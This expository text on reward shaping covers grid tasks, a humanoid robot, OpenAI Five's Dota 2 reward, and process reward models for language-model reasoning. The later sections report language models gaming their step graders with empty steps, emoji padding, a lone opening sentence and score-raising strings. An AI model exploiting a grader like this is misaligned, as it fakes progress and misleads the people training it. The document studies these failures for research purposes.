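On the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the straight-line potential or no shaping, and the area under the learning curve was larger by 0.27 to 0.39. The straight-line potential, which ignores barriers, gave no detectable benefit over no shaping. Both potentials satisfy the theorem, but the shortest-path potential requires a map with the route already worked out, which many real tasks lack.

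The researchers also tried rewarding increases in potential without penalizing decreases. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned its task. A round trip between two neighbouring cells took six actions, including turns. Repeating it forever was worth about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1.

Even with a good potential, some agents failed to learn. With the smaller view on the wall task, some agents using the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was the small reward for standing still, as at the closed end of the corridor. Without discounting, an agent that idles at the start until the time limit of 324 steps collects 3.24 from this reward, compared with about 0.1 in a successful run of 20 steps. Discounting makes the totals equal in theory, but PPO learns from rescaled rewards over short stretches. The researchers raised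 the potential by 1 so that idling brought a small penalty instead, but some agents still got stuck, so the problem must have at least one other cause.

### Direct and potential-based shaping on a running robot

Robot engineers mostly use direct shaping, which rewards the robot for every step it spends in a desirable state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared this with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot, modelled on one built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The policy controlled ten leg joints and had to make the robot run at a commanded speed and turn as instructed.

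All agents received the same basic rewards for following the commands smoothly. Some also received direct rewards for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.60 metres, and keeping the legs symmetrical. Others received the changes in those three quantities as rewards. The researchers tuned the weights for each method and trained ten agents with each.

| | Basic rewards only | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
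|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the basic reward across ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Average body height | not given | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally and ended with a slightly higher basic reward. Its main advantage was consistency. The variance between runs was about half that of direct shaping, and results changed much less when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When direct shaping terms had large weights, agents pursued the shaping reward at the expense of running. The reward for an upright body did the most harm, since a running robot has to lean and sway.

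The agents' heights differed in the same way. Those trained with direct shaping ran almost exactly at the 0.60 metres the designers had guessed, while the others ran about 4 centimetres taller. Agents trained on basic rewards alone ran with their legs turned inward and often failed when turning, and both kinds of shaping fixed this. The agents trained with direct shaping followed the commanded speed most closely.

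The experiment did not use the theorem's exact formula. Training was unstable with γ in the shaping term, so Jeon and colleagues paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent went on discounting its rewards at 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. The size of the departure is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the safe reward, and the remainder is a direct reward of one hundredth of the potential at every step. That remainder is probably too small to explain the results, but a robot could in principle still collect it by staying in a state with high potential.

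## The shaped reward of OpenAI Five

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, two games to none. It had trained for ten months on a hand-written reward that was not potential-based, so no theorem guaranteed that an agent collecting more of it would win more often. Berner and colleagues published the list of rewards, several experiments on them and an appendix of mishaps.

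A Dota 2 team loses when the main building of its base, the ancient, falls. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes. Killing creeps and enemy heroes yields gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises a hero's level. Five copies of one neural network controlled OpenAI Five's heroes. The network learned by PPO from games against its current version and, a fifth of the time, older versions.

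### What earned a reward

The team wrote the reward at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
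| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Health, from zero to full | 2 | The hero whose health changes |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | The hero who lands it |

Killing an enemy hero and landing the last hit on a creep, the blow that kills it, both help a team, but they have negative entries in the reward table because the gold and experience they bring are rewarded separately. Berner and colleagues judged those rewards too high and subtracted part of them. The entry for a last hit is about −0.16, yet a last hit still earned about 0.4 in total, so the gold and experience must have been worth about 0.56. If killing a hero brought 300 gold and 200 experience, the total reward would be 1.8 for the gold plus 0.4 for the experience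 minus 0.6 for the kill, or 1.6.

Rewarding kills mainly through gold also makes the reward depend on which hero dies. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* explains that richer, more important heroes yield more gold when they die, and that gold reflects how quickly a team can buy upgrades. A flat bonus per kill would have given the same reward each time a weak hero was repeatedly killed as for killing a strong one.

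The health reward follows a curve that makes the last points of health the most valuable. A hero loses about 0.25 in reward when falling from full health to three-quarters, and about 0.93 when falling from one quarter to zero, not counting the penalty for dying. The designers set this curve once and never tuned it.

### Enemies, game time and team spirit

Three adjustments turned these entries into the reward the agent received. One was to subtract the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides gains 500 gold in a quiet stretch of play, each earns 3 for the gold and loses 3 to the subtraction. OpenAI said this was to stop the agents from finding situations in which both teams profit. The same network usually played both sides, so without the subtraction it could have learned a truce in which everyone gathered gold and both teams were rewarded.

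The subtraction still leaves a team that is ahead with a reason to delay its win, since it can go on earning more than its opponents. The adjustment for game time weakens that incentive, although Berner and colleagues introduced it for another reason. Heroes grow so powerful during a game that most of the reward arrives late, and the agent would have learned mainly from the final stages. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

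0.6^(minutes played ÷ 10)

After 30 minutes, the multiplier is 0.216, so a barracks is worth 1.30 to each hero, while a win is still worth 5. To match the reward for winning, a hero would need about 830 gold at the start of a game and about 3,900 after 30 minutes.

The third adjustment, team spirit, determines how much of a hero's reward goes to its teammates. If ρ is the reward a hero earns itself and τ is the team spirit, a number between 0 and 1, the hero receives

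r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ × (average ρ of the team)

Suppose τ = 0.3 and one hero earns a solo reward of 1 while its teammates earn nothing. The team's average is 0.2, so that hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The five shares still add up to 1. With τ = 1, each hero would receive 0.2.

Full sharing of rewards matches the goal best, because it removes any gain from taking gold that a teammate could use better. But it makes learning noisier, since each hero's reward then also depends on what the four others do. In short training runs, agents with no team spirit improved fastest at first, but agents with a team spirit of 0.5 soon overtook them. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best late in training, but their comparison covered only the early part.

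Irpan (2018), a researcher outside OpenAI, was at first surprised that a single number could produce teamwork among networks that could not send each other messages. It seemed less surprising on reflection, because each network's input includes its teammates' positions, health and use of abilities, which is enough to infer what they are doing.

### Why the potential theorem does not apply

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledged that its guarantees don't apply. The reward for gold is enough to invalidate them. Suppose a hero gains 1,000 gold at the start of a game, which earns a reward of 6, and then spends it. If the potential were 0.006 times the gold in hand, spending the gold would reduce the hero's total reward by 6. OpenAI Five's heroes kept the 6 and could earn up to 0.6 more for spending the gold. They also kept the reward for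 gold they lost.

A designer could instead base the potential on the total gold a hero has gained, which doesn't fall when the hero spends. The final step of the game would then have to subtract the whole amount, as with the checkpoint reward in Google Research Football, but OpenAI Five's reward didn't do this. An agent could therefore have preferred a slightly lower chance of winning if it came with enough extra gold.

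The health reward comes much closer to the required form, because it depends on a hero's current health. A hero that takes damage and then heals regains roughly the reward it lost, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating the cycle.

### How far ahead the agent looked

Berner and colleagues defined the horizon, the game time over which rewards count, as 1/(1 − γ) steps of 0.133 seconds each. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. They concluded that the training could assign credit accurately over such times.

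The longer horizon may also have improved the agent's play by making its reward a better match for winning. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 20,000 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full value on the first move, so the agent's early play depends almost entirely on the intermediate rewards. A longer horizon gives the win more weight and reduces the relative weight of gold and kills in the next minute. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent improved for this reason or because it could trace credit further back.

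OpenAI Five's horizon eventually reached 840 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the final discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, so on the first move a win 20,000 steps away is worth about 4 per cent of its full value. The increase from 360 seconds turned out not to matter much. After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final set-up. Rerun's horizon never went above 360 seconds, yet it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games.

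With generalized advantage estimation at λ = 0.95, almost all the credit an action received for results minutes later had to come through the critic's value estimates. The training data also came in segments of about 34 seconds of play, most of which did not include the end of a game.

A longer horizon may also have led the agent to neglect short-term gold. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the agent was only about as good as the median player at last hits, according to the professional commentator Blitz. OpenAI interpreted this as the agent giving up quick gold for long-term control of the map. After the agent lost to professional teams that August, Raiman worried in an interview with Synced (2018) that putting long-term goals first might have made it lose too much gold early in the game. Neither explanation is based on an experiment, and the agent may just have been bad at last hits.

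### A separate estimate of the chance of winning

The critic predicted the shaped return, so a high estimate could mean that the bots were close to winning or just that they were about to earn a lot of gold. In June 2018 the team added an output to the network that estimated only the chance of winning. It learned much as a critic does. In the last piece of a game, the target was 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In every earlier piece, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of that piece.

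In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning dropped after about five minutes, when it lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, its heroes killed three opponents in a row, and the estimate rose to 95 per cent. Early versions of Rerun produced estimates for the same game that partly reflected which team was ahead, and later versions' estimates were close to those of the agent that played it.

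The output was also useful for choosing heroes. At the start of a game, the main thing that varies is which heroes are on each team, so the first prediction rates the line-up. OpenAI calculated it in advance for millions of possible match-ups and searched for the best choice at each turn. OpenAI (2018) reported the predictions for three games that August against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals:

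| Game | Predicted chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Won |
| 2 | 76.2% | Won |
| 3, with heroes chosen by the audience to be difficult | 2.9% | Lost |

Human observers had thought the first match-up was about even. Three games are too few to show that the percentages were accurate. The network had also learned to estimate them from games against itself, in which both teams had its strengths and weaknesses.

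This estimate resembles the values that football analysts use, and changes in it could in principle have served as a reward. OpenAI used it to inspect the agent and choose heroes. Apart from a very weak influence on the shared network, it did not affect the policy's training.

Raiman and colleagues trained further outputs to predict, from the network's internal memory, events such as the fall of a particular tower. In the first OG game, these outputs predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second game, they stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. Raiman and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The predictions show that the memory contained information about coming attacks, but some of it may have been just the heroes' positions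 and which side was stronger, which an observer could also use to guess the next target.

### Training on wins and losses alone

To find out how much the intermediate rewards contributed, Berner and colleagues trained an agent rewarded only for the result. They rated it with TrueSkill, a system in which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 per cent of games. The agent reached 155, high enough to consistently beat a hand-written program that scored about 100 and could defeat beginners. This surprised the researchers. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254.

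The experiment used far less computation than OpenAI Five, so the gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure the value of shaping. In other experiments at the same small scale, agents with the shaped reward passed 175 and learned much faster. The comparison also changed the horizon along with the reward. The agent trained on results had a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds, and with the shorter horizon the result would hardly have affected how it learned the opening moves. Even with the longer horizon, it played the beginning of the game less well and was better at coordinating fights near the end, when the result was not far off.

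The earlier one-against-one bot that trained on results alone reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best bot with shaped rewards. These ratings are on a different scale from those for the full game, where a rating of 100 was not enough to beat amateurs. In the one-against-one game, 70 meant semi-professional play.

Players sometimes block their own creeps by standing in front of them to slow them down. The one-against-one bot learned to do this from a reward written for the purpose. OpenAI reports that a two-against-two agent, left training while a team member was on vacation, later learned to block creeps without such a reward.

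### Where reward and winning came apart

At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever approached. Group fights brought quick rewards, but the team missed the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. According to Berner and colleagues, this lowered the long-term reward and weakened the team's play. Better play therefore earned more reward over a long enough period, but the agent was stuck in a habit that brought rewards sooner.

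They responded by assigning each hero at random to certain lanes during training and penalizing it by 0.15 for every second it spent elsewhere. At the start of a game, the penalty for 34 seconds in the wrong lane would exceed the reward for winning. The rule could have taught bad play, since moving all five heroes together is often a good strategy later in a game, but it applied only until a randomly chosen time. When the researchers compared early training with and without the lane assignments, they found little benefit and concluded that the rule may not have been necessary.

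A second fault was a bug that, for part of 2018, gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, although a higher level makes a hero stronger. The agent that beat amateur teams in June had trained with this bug. OpenAI showed that training went better after it fixed this and several other bugs together, so the harm from this one alone is unknown.

In the forum post *jsevillamol's Shortform*, jsevillamol took the case as evidence against the view that small errors in a goal grow large under optimization, but called it "hardly conclusive". A reply pointed out that the agent had many other shaped rewards. The timing of the penalty may matter more, because heroes usually reach level 25 only late in a long game and OpenAI Five often won early, so the penalty would seldom have applied. An agent could also avoid it by winning sooner. A similar penalty at level 5 would have been a much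 harder test. jsevillamol suggests deliberately distorting a reward by increasing amounts to see when behaviour breaks down.

A team member found by accident the clearest case of an agent winning more often without earning more shaped reward. While debugging, the team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward was about the same. The numbers were left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit and no longer carried information about the game. Changing them in other random directions always made the agent worse.

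Berner and colleagues believe that training missed this improvement because it optimized the shaped reward, which barely changed. They don't know why zero was special. The effect was small, since a 55 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of a little over one TrueSkill point, while identical training runs differed by about two. But it shows that two versions of an agent can earn the same shaped reward and win at different rates, in which case training on that reward doesn't favor the better one.

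Rerun had a different problem with an item called Divine Rapier, which drops when its owner dies and can then pass to the enemy. As the agent began to use it, its reward and TrueSkill fell. When the researchers banned the item, the agent's skill continued to improve. They suspect that such a valuable item passing between teams made the reward too variable for the critic to learn reliable estimates. If so, the fault lay in the value estimates. The reward fell along with the agent's skill, so it was giving the right signal.

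A large reward can also have no effect because the agent never earns it. A team that defeats Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, gets the Aegis, an item that brings a dead hero back to life. The Aegis carried a reward of 5 for every hero. Early agents were too weak to defeat Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough, they would already have learned to avoid him. The researchers kept the reward the same and randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that weak agents sometimes defeated him.

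### Why the reward served well anyway

Berner and colleagues write that their initial choice of rewards "worked fairly well". They compared the intermediate rewards as a group with training on results alone, but they do not report testing different weights for gold, kills or buildings, or training without the subtraction of enemy rewards or the scaling by game time. They explain that experiments were too expensive to examine every detail. Their tests of team spirit and lane assignments covered about the first week of training, at an eighth of Rerun's batch size, and they ran most settings only once.

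OpenAI attributes the agent's success to scale. When the agent lost twice to professionals in August 2018, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) blamed too little training, bugs and too much scripted behaviour. By April 2019, the agent had used eight times as much computation and, according to OpenAI, won 99.9 per cent of games against the August version. Both the team and Irpan had expected such long games to require new methods, and Irpan was surprised that ordinary PPO could manage them.

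OpenAI Five kept winning more as it trained, which is also some evidence that it wasn't finding ways to collect reward without winning. If it had been, more training should eventually have made it better at collecting reward and worse at winning. The public then had four days to look for weaknesses. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although people had abandoned over 40 per cent of the games it won, and 29 teams beat it.

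The rules of Dota 2 probably helped prevent reward hacking. A hero that gathers gold becomes stronger if it spends the gold sensibly, whereas a robot that vibrates against a football gets no closer to scoring. A script chose OpenAI Five's purchases, so the agent couldn't waste its gold on useless items. Destroyed towers and barracks stay destroyed, so the agent couldn't collect those rewards in a loop. A team that gathers gold while the enemy attacks its base also soon loses the game and all further income, while the boat in CoastRunners could circle its lagoon without interruption.

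The researchers also measured success in a way the agent didn't train on. Throughout the project, a separate set of computers played each new version against opponents of known skill and calculated its TrueSkill rating from wins and losses. When the rating fell after the team introduced a new action, they went back and introduced it more slowly. They also changed training settings when progress stalled, and reversed changes that didn't help. This process didn't assign credit to individual actions, but it gave the team a chance to notice when a higher shaped reward had stopped producing wins.

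## Rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning

In Dota 2, a hero has to play reasonably well to collect gold, but a language model rewarded for each step of its reasoning can easily write another step, whether or not it helps. The risk of reward hacking depends on what the process reward model (PRM) has learned to recognize and how developers turn its scores into a reward.

### How a process reward model is built

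Developers start with an ordinary language model and train it to give a score, usually between 0 and 1, at the end of each step. They train it on solutions with a label on every step. A step is often a line or a paragraph.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The workers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. For labelling, the researchers favoured solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current process reward model (PRM), since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

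*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses rollouts instead of human workers to label each step. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it eight times, and checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

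Hard labels can be wrong in both directions. If the model recovers from a mistaken step one time in ten, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of eight rollouts will succeed and the step will be labelled correct. If the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only one time in 20 even after a correct step, there is a 66 per cent chance that all eight rollouts will fail and the step will be labelled a mistake.

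Other labels come from language models that judge the steps directly. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89 per cent of steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single check. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

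### Correct steps and steps that make success likelier

A soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of a partial solution's undiscounted value under the policy of the model that finishes it. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore estimates value, much like a critic. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should instead judge whether the current step is correct, whatever happens later.

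The two targets, correctness and the chance of success, often differ. "Let x be the number of apples" is correct but may not change the chance of success. An arithmetic slip that the model usually corrects two lines later is incorrect but does little harm. If a problem is far beyond the model's ability, the model will probably fail even after a correct first step.

Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In the first test, ProcessBench, a PRM must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the second, the PRM picked one of eight attempts at a problem, and the researchers checked whether that attempt's final answer was correct.

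| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answers when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the tests, although the differences in the last column are small. Rollout labels are based on whether rollouts reach the right answer, so they suit a test of final answers better than a test of finding errors. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 54 per cent of flawless solutions, compared with 86 per cent for the PRM trained on human labels. One would expect training on rollouts to make a PRM reject correct solutions, because rollouts can fail even after correct steps.

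*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success, which is the step's advantage. A true statement that doesn't change that chance gets no reward. The method estimates the change with rollouts from a separate policy, which can be weaker than the one being trained.

### From step scores to a reward

PPO can give each step's score as a reward at the end of that step, so the return includes the sum of the scores. GRPO usually requires one number for the whole attempt, such as the mean, the lowest score or the score of the last step. It then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, so the step scores affect which attempts it reinforces but not which steps within an attempt.

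Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. The table shows how the reward changes if the policy adds a restatement that scores 0.95 or stops after the first step.

| Rule | Four steps | With a restatement added | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.90 | 3.85 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

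Adding up the step scores favours longer solutions, while using the lowest score favours solutions that say as little as possible. Averaging the scores can favour either longer or shorter solutions. These effects come from how the scores are combined, so they would remain even if every score were accurate.

### A model that learned to write empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed early on the danger of adding up rewards across steps. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a score for each step from a process reward model (PRM) trained on rollout labels.

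The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". These five steps contain no mathematics, but together they earned 4.78, almost as much as a correct answer. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. The emoji scored 0.20 and the word "nothing" scored 0.13, and since no score was negative, even these raised the total. The whole solution had a return of 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps, since no step can score above 1.

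| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers plus PRM scores | 11.16% |

The last figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. An outcome reward was present throughout and didn't prevent the collapse. Gao and colleagues also added nonsense steps to the end of correct solutions, or repeated a step in the middle. Both changes raised the return above the original solution's. The model had found a small reward it could collect without limit, as the soccer robot did when it vibrated against the ball.

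Wang and colleagues had earlier rewarded each step using the same kind of labels, without reporting such a collapse. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH, and to 31.3 per cent when trained with a reward model that scored only the whole solution. They limited sequences to 512 tokens and used a learning rate a tenth of the one Gao and colleagues used for their small model. Either choice could have kept the model from learning to raise its reward by padding, but neither team tested this.

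### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding PRMs

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, some of whose researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd, released a reasoning model trained largely on outcome rewards. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs among the project's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

One problem with rewarding each step is that general reasoning has no obvious division into steps. Another is that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Long reasoning probably makes both problems worse. When a model tries an approach, abandons it and tries another, it is unclear whether the first attempt was a mistake or useful exploration.

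DeepSeek's remaining reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Its account includes no figures, so "inevitably" is the company's judgement. Retraining the PRM to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek accepts that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concludes that their benefits in large-scale training were limited compared with the computation they added. It also says its failure with PRMs doesn't prove that they can't produce effective reasoning models.

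### Two graders that failed in opposite ways

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a PRM's score is the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. They ran the experiment with two openly available PRMs.

Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. During training, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent, or about one of the year's 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like mathematics but were wrong.

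To find out what had raised the score, Tiwari and colleagues tested the policy on the 2025 problems and had GPT-4o reword its answers without changing the mathematics.

| Answers to the 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 (43 per cent) of that gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so the drop probably reflects phrasing the policy had learned because it scored well. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57 per cent to content, but the reasoning may not have improved, since accuracy hardly changed. A wrong solution can keep a persuasive structure after rewording.

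The other grader was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first incorrect step, so the reward was the lowest score of any step. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The difference follows from what each grader measures. On a hard problem, an opening sentence leaves the chance of success low, so the Skywork PRM would give it little reward. To score well, the policy had to write an ending like that of a successful solution. With the Qwen PRM, every mathematical claim risked a low score and none could raise the minimum, so the policy did best by making no claims.

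These failures also need different fixes. The Skywork policy was exploiting errors in a frozen value estimate, since a perfect estimate of success would give a finished wrong solution a score of 0. The Qwen PRM correctly gave the opening sentence 1.0, because the sentence contains no mistake. The problem was using the absence of errors as the reward, so a more accurate PRM would not have helped.

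Other tests in the study show how hard such failures are to predict. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, the strings raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the Qwen PRM's average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet the policy trained on the Qwen PRM reached a perfect score faster. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, while the policy could leave the solution out.

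### How far the result extends

The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it rarely produced a correct solution that either PRM could reward. The experiment also had no outcome reward. Adding one would have made the opening sentence worth less than a correct answer. But on problems this hard, most GRPO groups would have contained only wrong attempts. The outcome reward has no effect in such groups, so the PRM's scores alone would have determined which attempts the training favoured.

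*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that the difficulty of the problems can't be the whole explanation. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at about 53 per cent accuracy, without access to correct answers. When any of three PRMs supplied the reward, accuracy fell to between 0 and 2.2 per cent within 30 to 40 training steps. One run first improved to 55.2 per cent at step 20, so a short trial would have looked like a success. Two of the three PRMs had 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the policy, which suggests that using a larger grader is not enough to prevent the collapse. Like those of Tiwari and colleagues, these experiments used a small policy and no outcome reward.

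### Stress tests without training

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in five PRMs by editing finished solutions without changing the answer. They added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". They applied these edits to 4,687 solutions, some of them deliberately corrupted, and scored the results with each PRM.

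Restatements raised the score by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of solutions graded by the Qwen PRM. Reordering did the same in 32.8 per cent of those graded by the Math-Shepherd PRM, and the correlation between that PRM's scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to about 0.23. Confident wording had little effect on any of the PRMs. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model, asked to judge the steps without special training, was less accurate than most of the PRMs on unedited solutions but much less sensitive to the edits.

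Shihab and colleagues also worked out when restatements pay under a mean. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the policy adds m steps with an average score of q, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (q − r)

Adding four restatements that score 0.9 to six steps that average 0.6 raises the mean by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Solutions with lower original averages gain more. Restatements that score below the solution's average lower the mean. This is roughly what happened with the Math-Shepherd PRM, whose average score fell slightly when restatements were added, but its scores also became less correlated with correctness.

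The study didn't train a policy, so it shows where PRMs can be exploited but not that a policy would learn to exploit them in training. The edits also didn't include removing the whole solution, the exploit that had worked best against the Qwen PRM.

### Step scores in search

A PRM can also help without training the policy, by picking the best of many solutions the policy writes. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only in this way. They multiplied the step scores to estimate the chance that every step was correct, and chose the solution with the highest product from up to 1,860 per problem. The chosen solution was right on 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems. The PRM beat majority voting and a model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared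 with 61.3 for majority voting and 63.8 for the model trained on final answers.

Search is safer than training because the policy doesn't change in response to the scores. A solution made of emoji will win only if the policy happens to write one. But choosing from more solutions also gives the PRM more chances to pick a mistake that looks good. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, calculated the effect for a simplified grader that accepts or rejects whole solutions. If a share p of solutions is right, and the grader accepts all of them along with a share α of the wrong ones, then accuracy can't exceed

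p / (p + (1 − p)α)

however many solutions the policy writes. With α = 0.3, the limit is 77 per cent when half the solutions are right, but only 3.3 per cent when one in 100 is. Rejecting correct solutions does less harm. A grader that rejects some of them but never accepts a wrong one can still approach 100 per cent, given enough attempts.

In practice, PRMs tend to make the more harmful mistake of approving incorrect steps. Agrawal and colleagues report that the Qwen PRM recognized 95 per cent of correct steps in one benchmark but only 31 per cent of incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1 per cent of steps are correct, although only 14.2 per cent of solutions are correct throughout, so a model can do fairly well by approving most steps. This tendency may also explain why none of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues compared did better than a majority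 vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2 per cent.

### Step scores in training

PRMs have helped in some training runs, usually alongside an outcome reward. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues used the same small Skywork PRM that Tiwari and colleagues' policy had exploited. They gave its scores a weight of 3, correct answers 4 and proper formatting 1. They took a weighted average of the step scores and divided it by a number that grows slowly with the number of steps, so padding with extra steps tended to lower the reward.

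Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 28.7 to 36.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while its average answer there shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. It started out far more capable than the policy in *Reward Under Attack*, so correct answers were common enough for the outcome reward to matter. The PRM's contribution is less clear, because models rewarded for correctness and brevity from the same starting point reached up to 31.3 per cent, fewer than two problems out of 30 behind.

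An outcome reward isn't always necessary. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter PRM, which wrote out its reasons for judging each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. The trained model averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent when trained on known answers and 44.1 per cent when trained with a PRM that judged the steps without giving reasons. With both PRMs, the reward was only the final verdict, and an attempt received no reward if it gave more than one answer or continued after the answer. Even so, the researchers reported that models trained with PRMs of this kind learned to exploit them, and they had to add countermeasures.

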